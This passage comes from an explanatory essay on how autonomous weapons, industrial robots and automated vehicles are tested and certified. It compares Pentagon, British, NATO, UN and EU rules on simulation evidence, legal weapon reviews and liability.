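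But the memo makes refusing harder than approving. An official who rejects a request must send a written explanation to a joint task force, and neither account of the memo mentions a similar duty for one who approves. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a busy official will tend to choose the option that takes less work. The Pentagon could correct this by asking for a one-page explanation of either decision, with approvals listing any untested conditions.

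Simulation could also save time without reducing scrutiny. In a separate review of weapon testing, GAO recommended that test policies require repeated testing with *digital twins*, simulations that engineers keep matched to a particular real system. It also recommended that programmes involve testers when they first plan a purchase. Testers who join that early can ask for a snow model or a real jammer before the schedule is fixed, rather than only reporting at the end that it is missing. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

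### Britain and NATO

The United Kingdom gives more of the responsibility to the organisations that develop and use the systems. Its Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI, in November 2024. The directive covers AI throughout defence, including software that only advises, so it applies to systems that the American directive excludes. It requires the main defence organisations to appoint senior officers responsible for their use of AI and to assess the ethical risks of each project. Riskier projects need approval from more senior people.

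This makes it easier to find out who accepted a risk. But the senior officers belong to organisations that may want the system, and Britain has no direct equivalent of the American test office, which reports to the legislature. The British ministry does have its own safety regulators, which are separate from the commands they regulate. One of them covers military aviation, and its rules also apply to drones.

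Britain created its military aviation regulator after a fire destroyed an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan in September 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had prepared an assurance case for the aircraft's safety, and another company, QinetiQ, was the independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave's public review in 2009 found the case badly flawed and concluded that QinetiQ had failed to check it properly. Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades. An independent adviser therefore offers little protection without the time, data and willingness to find that the case is wrong.

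NATO, by contrast, leaves each member government to decide whether its own military systems have passed testing. One of the principles of responsible use in its 2021 AI strategy calls for testing and assuring each application within well-defined uses throughout its life. A 2024 revision called for an alliance-wide approach to testing AI. These texts help allies use the same terms.

This becomes a problem when allies fight together or host one another's forces. Suppose an American autonomous weapon defends an airfield in another NATO country. The host's pilots fly through its field of fire, and the host's citizens live nearby, but American officials decided that the tests were sufficient. Gallego asked Hegseth whether allies had received briefings about autonomous weapons on their territory. A briefing would be more useful if it listed the untested conditions, because the host could then keep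 its aircraft out of them.

### What lawyers need from the tests

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States hasn't joined the protocol, but its directive requires a preliminary legal review before an autonomous weapon enters formal development and a completed one before fielding.

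Lawyers first check whether a treaty bans the weapon outright. They then ask whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether forces can aim it at a specific military target and limit its effects. For a rifle or a bomb, they can rely on measurements of its accuracy and its blast. For an autonomous weapon, the second question depends on how its software tells targets from everything else, so they need evidence about its mistakes:

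- The conditions in which testers ran it, and those they left out.
- Its error rates for each kind of person and object that the law protects.
- Its behaviour when it is uncertain, loses contact or meets an enemy's decoys.
- The time an operator has to cancel an attack, and how often operators in tests succeeded.

An overall error rate can hide a much higher error rate for one kind of target. Suppose a drone wrongly attacks one vehicle in every 1,000 it sees. If one vehicle in 100 is an ambulance and all the mistakes involve ambulances, the drone attacks 10 per cent of the ambulances it sees. A lawyer who reads only the overall rate would have no reason to ask about ambulances.

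Simulated evidence is even harder for a lawyer to judge. A report of no wrongful attacks in 100,000 simulated encounters may sound conclusive to someone without technical training. To interpret it, the lawyer has to know what the simulated ambulances looked like, whether any simulated civilians carried rifles, how closely the simulated sensor images matched real ones, and what use an official accredited the simulator for. Most lawyers would need an engineer to explain these details. If the only engineer available works for the developer, the legal review is less independent than it appears.

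It is also hard to derive a pass mark from the law. Commanders may not carry out an attack if they expect civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and whether harm is excessive depends on the particular attack. Tests can show that a drone misidentifies vehicles more often in snow, but they can't establish in advance that every attack in snow will be lawful or unlawful. A reviewer can therefore approve a weapon with restrictions, such as barring it from roads that ambulances use. Testers then have to check that the weapon or its operators can keep to those restrictions.

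Reviewers also have to decide when an updated weapon needs a new review. A different warhead is an obvious change, but a software update can alter which vehicles a drone attacks without any visible change. Under the counter-drone memo, American lawyers should generally complete their reviews within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. That may be enough for a jammer much like one they have already reviewed. How well they can review a learned policy in that time depends largely on whether the "necessary information" includes the test data or only the developer's summary.

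Only a minority of states are known to have a regular procedure for these reviews, and few publish the results, which Article 36 doesn't require. Governments have good reasons to keep some details secret, but secrecy prevents lawyers in one country from learning what evidence those in another accepted as sufficient, and makes it hard to tell whether a review was careful or a formality. A state could publish the questions its reviewers asked, the kinds of test they relied on and any restrictions they imposed without revealing how to defeat the weapon.

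### The talks in Geneva

For more than ten years, governments have discussed international rules for autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so any single state can block them.

In 2019, the member states adopted eleven non-binding principles. Under these principles, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and developers should assess and reduce risks during design, development, testing and deployment. The 2024 and 2025 drafts of a fuller text also called for human judgment and control suited to the context, with limits on a weapon's targets, area and duration of use. The 2019 principles don't establish how much testing is enough or who should judge it.

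In November 2026, a five-day review conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an international instrument. The group will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a binding one by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the decision a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument remained possible, according to Anews, a Turkish news outlet.

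The main dispute is whether new law is needed. In earlier rounds of the talks, the United States argued that the existing law of war already covers autonomous weapons and preferred non-binding standards and good national practice. Its 2023 political declaration on military AI, which dozens of other states have endorsed, calls for rigorous testing but is not legally binding. Russia has also maintained that existing law is enough and voted against UN General Assembly resolutions on the subject in 2023 and 2024.

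The states that want a treaty, with Austria among the most active, reply that existing law leaves each government to decide for itself what counts as adequate human control and testing. Many favour a two-part treaty that would ban weapons that nobody can control or use lawfully, and would regulate the rest. In autumn 2026, 163 states in a General Assembly committee supported a resolution calling for negotiations.

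The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference hadn't agreed to negotiate a binding instrument immediately. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the others.

A ban on unpredictable weapons would require someone to decide from test evidence which weapons are unpredictable. A drone that attacks the wrong vehicle once in every 50 attempts, whatever the weather, is dangerous but fairly predictable. A drone that made no mistakes in 300 dry-weather trials but has never been tested in snow has a better record, yet it is less predictable. If the experts define predictability as a low failure rate, states can satisfy the rule by testing in easy conditions. A better definition would require the state to show how the weapon behaves and how often it fails in each condition in which the state permits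 its use.

Even under a binding agreement, each state might still judge its own evidence, because states are unlikely to show foreign inspectors software and test results that reveal how to defeat a weapon. They could still publish how they test, as Regan and Davidovic suggest. Useful details would include the kinds of scenario, the number of live and simulated trials, and the position of the official who can halt approval. Other governments could then check that someone independent had examined the weapon, though they would still have to trust that person's conclusion.

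## Rules for robots in industry and on public roads

In the European Union, a company must show that a factory robot or driverless vehicle is safe before putting it on the market. Simulated results can be part of the evidence, but how much they count depends on the machine. A factory robot repeats a limited set of movements, so engineers can measure the most dangerous ones on the robot itself and use simulation mainly for planning. A driverless vehicle meets far more situations than engineers can stage on a test track, so regulators have worked out in detail when simulated results may count as evidence.

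### One robot cell

Suppose a factory wants a robot arm to lift boxes off a conveyor and stack them on pallets. Workers approach several times a shift to remove damaged boxes. The firm that combines the arm, gripper, conveyor and guards into a working cell is called the *integrator*. Under European law, it normally counts as the cell's manufacturer and has to assess the cell's risks.

ISO 12100, the general international standard for machine safety, sets out the procedure for assessing and reducing risk. The integrator describes who will use the cell and how, including foreseeable misuse such as climbing over the conveyor to save time. For each hazard, the integrator estimates how badly someone could be hurt and how likely that is, then decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the integrator first tries to make the design itself safer, for example by using a slower arm. Guards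 and sensors come next, and warnings last. Each change can create new hazards, so the integrator then repeats the assessment.

In the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the standard for industrial robots, Part 1 covers the arm and Part 2 covers the finished cell. The edition includes limits on contact with people that used to be in a separate document. It also refers to collaborative applications instead of collaborative robots, because an arm that is safe near people when fitted with a rubber gripper isn't safe when fitted with a blade. Companies can meet the legal requirements in other ways, but if they follow a standard that the EU has officially listed, their machine is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers.

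In this cell, a laser scanner stops the arm when someone comes too close. Safety standards assume that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. If the simulated arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop, a worker covers 0.64 metres in that time. If the real arm takes 0.6 seconds because its gripper is heavier than the simulated one, the worker covers 0.96 metres. A scanner set up using the simulation would therefore trigger when the worker is already 0.32 metres too close.

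Contact force is harder to predict. A simple model treats the hand as a spring:

F = v√(μk), with 1/μ = 1/m_hand + 1/m_robot

F is the peak force, v is the arm's speed, k is the stiffness of the hand, and m_hand and m_robot are the moving masses. With typical values for a hand (0.6 kg and 75,000 newtons per metre) and a moving robot mass of 12 kg, an arm at 1.3 metres per second hits a free hand with about 270 newtons, just under the 280-newton limit for a brief impact. A hand resting against a pallet can't move away, so μ rises to 12 kg and the force to about 1,230 newtons. That can crush a hand, but the same movement would pass a simulated test that leaves out the pallet.

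| Question about the cell | What simulation can establish | What the integrator has to measure or check on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Can the arm reach a person outside the guards? | The arm's reach in every position | The guards as the fitters installed them |
| How far does the arm travel after a stop signal? | Which positions and loads are likely to be worst | Stopping time and distance in those cases, with the real gripper and heaviest box |
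| How hard can the arm hit or squeeze someone? | Where it could trap a hand, and a first estimate of the force | Force and pressure at those points, with a sensor that yields as a hand does |
| Does the scanner detect everyone? | Blind spots in the layout | Detection of real people in that hall's light and dust |

### Safety functions that learn

From 20 January 2027, Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, the Machinery Regulation, replaces the EU's machinery directive. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an outside body must assess those in which machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function. An outside body would have to examine a camera system in the palletising cell if it learned to recognise hands, kept learning in use and stopped the arm when it detected one. This rule wouldn't apply if the learned software only chose where to put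 the next box and an ordinary scanner stopped the arm.

The manufacturer must assess hazards from the ways it intends the machine's behaviour to evolve, and the machine must stay within its defined task and space. The machine must also be able to record data on its safety decisions, which the manufacturer must keep for a year, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. These duties fit a system that keeps learning, but it is less clear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that the manufacturer froze before sale. Such a network doesn't change in use, but it has the same main weakness, because nobody can tell from its weights which hands it will fail to detect.

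An outside body also faces the difficulty of proving that dangerous failures are rare. Designers of robot safety functions often have to show fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. They can calculate this for an ordinary safety circuit from the known failure rates of its relays and chips, but nobody has such figures for the parts of a neural network. Showing it by testing would take about 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 3.4 years of continuous running in a hundred robot cells. Keeping a conventional scanner as a backup is usually much easier.

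### When a simulator counts as evidence

Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU. It combines track tests with simulation. On the track, for example, a vehicle has to avoid a car ahead that brakes at 6 metres per second squared or more, and a pedestrian who walks out from behind an obstruction in a car park. The manufacturer may use simulation as well, if its simulator passes a *credibility assessment*. The 2022 text, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's online collection of laws, sets out what the manufacturer has to do:

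1. **State the purpose.** Describe what the simulation will test, its assumptions and limits, and how far simulated and real results may differ for that purpose.
2. **Judge what is at stake.** Consider how badly people could be hurt if the simulator is wrong, and how much its results influence the vehicle. This determines which models need the full assessment.
3. **Control the versions.** Keep every version that produced data for certification, and trace each result to its version. Random models must allow an exact rerun.
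4. **Account for the people and data.** Document the training of the teams that validate and use the simulator, and the quality of the measurements behind it.
5. **Verify the program.** Look for coding faults, estimate rounding and other numerical errors, and search for combinations of inputs that produce unrealistic behaviour. Vary the inputs slightly to find those that affect the result most.
6. **Validate against reality.** Choose measures such as detection rate or the moment braking begins, set thresholds, and compare real and simulated results in scenarios that cover as much of the operating envelope as possible.
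7. **Add a safety margin.** Estimate the errors in the inputs, parameters and structure of the model, calculate their combined effect on the result, and allow for it.
8. **Submit a simulation handbook.** The approval authority examines this record and may carry out physical tests of its own.

The seventh step is the easiest to skip and perhaps the most useful. Suppose a simulated shuttle travelling at 10 metres per second reacts in half a second, brakes at 5 metres per second squared and stops in 15 metres. If measurements show that the real shuttle can take 0.6 seconds to react and can brake as weakly as 4.5 metres per second squared, it can need 17.1 metres to stop. The manufacturer should not count a simulated run as a pass if the shuttle stops only 1.5 metres from a pedestrian, because the real shuttle could travel 2.1 metres further.

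The outcome defines "the envelope in which the virtual tool can be used". Like the Pentagon's accreditation, it is not a general approval of the simulator.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to report each year on whether their vehicles perform as they did in the original assessment, so authorities can eventually learn whether the simulated results held on the road. Manufacturers must notify authorities of safety-critical events without delay. If they have to correct a serious safety problem that a new kind of scenario revealed, they must report this within a month.

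The weak point is the choice of validation scenarios. The regulation requires enough of them to ensure that the simulator will perform the same way outside them, which no set of comparisons can guarantee. Fokkinga and colleagues' detector scored almost the same on real and simulated rainy nights, but its scores on real and simulated clear nights were very different. The manufacturer also proposes the thresholds, and the authority may not replace the manufacturer's judgment of its own team with the authority's. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) calls the EU rules general and qualitative. It adds that these rules and four similar frameworks were designed for single models, although a vehicle simulator combines models of tyres, sensors and traffic whose errors can add up.

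Even with a credible simulator, a safety assessment can be wrong. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) lists the requirements, the choice of scenarios, the rule for deciding whether a run passed and untested conditions as separate sources of error. The survey also advises assessors to distinguish between evidence that tests can find failures and evidence that supports an estimate of risk.

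The industry standard ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether engineers know about them and whether they are hazardous, as Hodge and colleagues explain. Engineers test the known hazardous scenarios directly and use methods such as randomised simulation to look for unknown ones. PAS 8800, a companion document on AI in road vehicles, requires artificial edge cases but does not specify how to produce them. A manufacturer can therefore comply without searching thoroughly, so an authority has to be able to judge how thorough the search was.

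### The United Nations rules

Many countries outside the EU base their vehicle law on UN regulations. The regulations on emergency braking, automated lane keeping and driver assistance already accept virtual tests that the manufacturer has validated against physical ones, according to *A Deployed Hybrid Vehicle-in-the-Loop Platform for Validating Cooperative Perception* (2026). The platform in that paper puts a real car among simulated ones. Its developers are still working on a measure of how closely the simulation matches reality, so the platform doesn't yet resolve whether such tests are credible.

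In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum approved two sets of rules for fully automated driving. One is a regulation that binds the countries that apply it, including EU members and Japan. The other is a *global technical regulation*, a template that countries such as the United States and China can turn into national law. UN News expected the rules to take effect in about a month (*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). But the treaty notice for the binding regulation, which the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, gives governments six months to object. The regulation takes effect around the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

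Both sets of rules require the manufacturer to submit an assurance case showing that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Under the draft template, authorities judge whether the simulator is suitable for supporting the claim and may demand demonstrations, audits or more tests, according to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). In March, Japan's representative told the forum that the drafts rely more on the assurance case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

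This approach suits vehicles that differ widely, and it prevents a manufacturer from training its software to pass a published test. But two authorities can reach different conclusions from the same file, and a small authority may lack the engineers to challenge a large manufacturer. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the European Commission has proposed guidance that would let authorities run their confirming tests in simulation, provided the tests stay within the simulator's capability. An authority that uses the manufacturer's own simulator can find faults in the driving software, but its tests will repeat any fault in the simulator.

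Governments are now discussing virtual alternatives to physical tests in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that they haven't settled how credible a simulator must be, how large the safety margins should be or what qualifications assessors need.

### A robot for a warehouse and an army

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems. A robot can count as high-risk either because AI serves as a safety component in a product that EU law requires an outside body to check, or because the Act lists its use. The list includes software that monitors workers' performance, so a warehouse robot that times the people around it could qualify even if it can't hurt them. Road vehicles stay under their own approval rules, which the EU must align with the Act's requirements when it revises them.

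Makers of high-risk systems must test them before sale against measures and thresholds set in advance. They must also keep signed and dated test reports in a technical file for ten years and build automatic logging into the systems. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The negotiations over the amendments also dealt with overlap between the Act and the Machinery Regulation, so a robot maker has to check the amended text to see which law sets a given duty.

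The Act doesn't apply to AI systems that companies supply, or armies use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Suppose a company sells a warehouse and an army the same wheeled robot, which carries 300 kg loads and brakes when its learned camera software detects a person.

| | Warehouse | Army, same model | Army, separate military version |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Applies if the robot is high-risk | The maker must still comply, because it also sells the model to civilians. The army's use is exempt. | Doesn't apply |
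| Machinery Regulation | Applies | Applies to the model | Doesn't apply if the maker specially designed and built the version for military purposes |
| Who judges the tests | The maker, and an outside body for some learned safety functions | The same, plus the army | The army, under national rules |

The company might create the military version by retraining the camera software to ignore smoke. If the retraining also makes the robot worse at detecting crouching people, no civilian body has to examine the change, even though the robot could injure a soldier as easily as a warehouse worker.

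EU lawmakers justified the exemption by arguing that member states are responsible for national security and that international law is better suited to governing lethal force. That reasoning makes sense for a weapon, but a robot that carries crates is not meant to use force. An army can close most of the regulatory gap through its contract. It could buy only robots that have passed the civilian checks and ask the company to repeat the relevant tests after each change made for military use.

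### Test records in court

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software, including AI, is a product whether or not it comes inside a machine. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later through updates or learning under their control. Free open-source software supplied outside a business is exempt.

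Suppose the warehouse robot hits a worker in the fog that rolls out of a cold store. The worker must prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, which is almost impossible without the company's records. Under the directive, a worker who makes a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its simulation logs. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and protects trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the robot was defective, and the company has to prove otherwise. (The worker can claim for the injury, but the warehouse can't use the directive to claim for its crushed stock, because it doesn't cover property that people use only for business.)

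A company gains little by responding with less testing to avoid embarrassing logs. It can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available, though countries may restrict this defence. A company that never simulated fog therefore can't rely on its own ignorance. The American government contractor defence gives suppliers the opposite incentive, because it requires them to warn only of dangers they know about.

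The directive has no general exemption for military products. But if the robot injures a soldier, the army may hold the crucial recordings and refuse to release them. A villager injured abroad may be unable to rely on European law.

### The United States

American vehicle makers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, and the government can order a recall if they don't. No federal safety rule specifically for automated driving was in force in May 2026, according to Inside Global Tech. In January, NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, asked for comments on the draft UN regulation, including its effect on innovation. The United States must now consider adopting it but can decline if it explains why, according to the agency's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). In factories, employers have a general duty to protect workers from recognised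 hazards, and the American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary.

The United States therefore relies more on lawsuits after an accident. These can be a strong incentive, because injured people can usually demand far more of a company's internal records than they could in Europe. However, someone must be harmed before anyone can sue. Uber might have used a simulator to find that its software had trouble with pedestrians outside crosswalks, but that simulator would have been examined, if at all, only after the death in Tempe.

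### What armed forces could borrow

Much of the vehicle credibility assessment could also be applied to the convoy truck. An army could state the purpose of its dust model, keep every version, identify the inputs that most affect the results and add stopping distance to allow for measured errors. The Pentagon's accreditation rules already require a record of the simulator's version, limitations and purpose. Directive 3000.09 calls for "sufficient confidence" in autonomous weapons, and a calculated margin would give officials a specific figure to accept or reject.

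Secrecy need not prevent outside review of military simulations. Carmakers show their simulation handbooks to an authority that can refuse approval, but they don't have to publish them. An army could give the same power to an outside body with security clearance. Armies would find it harder to share what happens in service. EU authorities pass manufacturers' yearly reports to one another, so they can learn of faults that first appeared in other countries. Armies are reluctant to tell even allies how their machines fail, so each may have to discover the same fault for itself.

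The enemy causes more trouble because it can change conditions deliberately. A safety margin based on one winter's measurements of road friction will usually hold the next winter, but not if an enemy pours oil on a bend. A yearly report is also too slow when jamming methods change within weeks. Sofia and colleagues propose *incremental certification*, in which a change to one part of a system requires a review of only the arguments that depend on it. This should work well for a new brake but is less convincing for a retrained neural network, because any of the network's responses may have changed.

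Civil rules also assume that a vehicle in trouble can usually make itself safe by stopping. Sofia and colleagues point out that in defence, continuing with reduced capability is often better than halting. A truck that stops in an ambush may get people in its convoy killed, and an enemy who knows that the truck brakes for people can stop it by laying a dummy across the road. If the army retrains the truck to drive on when it detects a dummy, the army also has to test how often the truck mistakes a person for a dummy.
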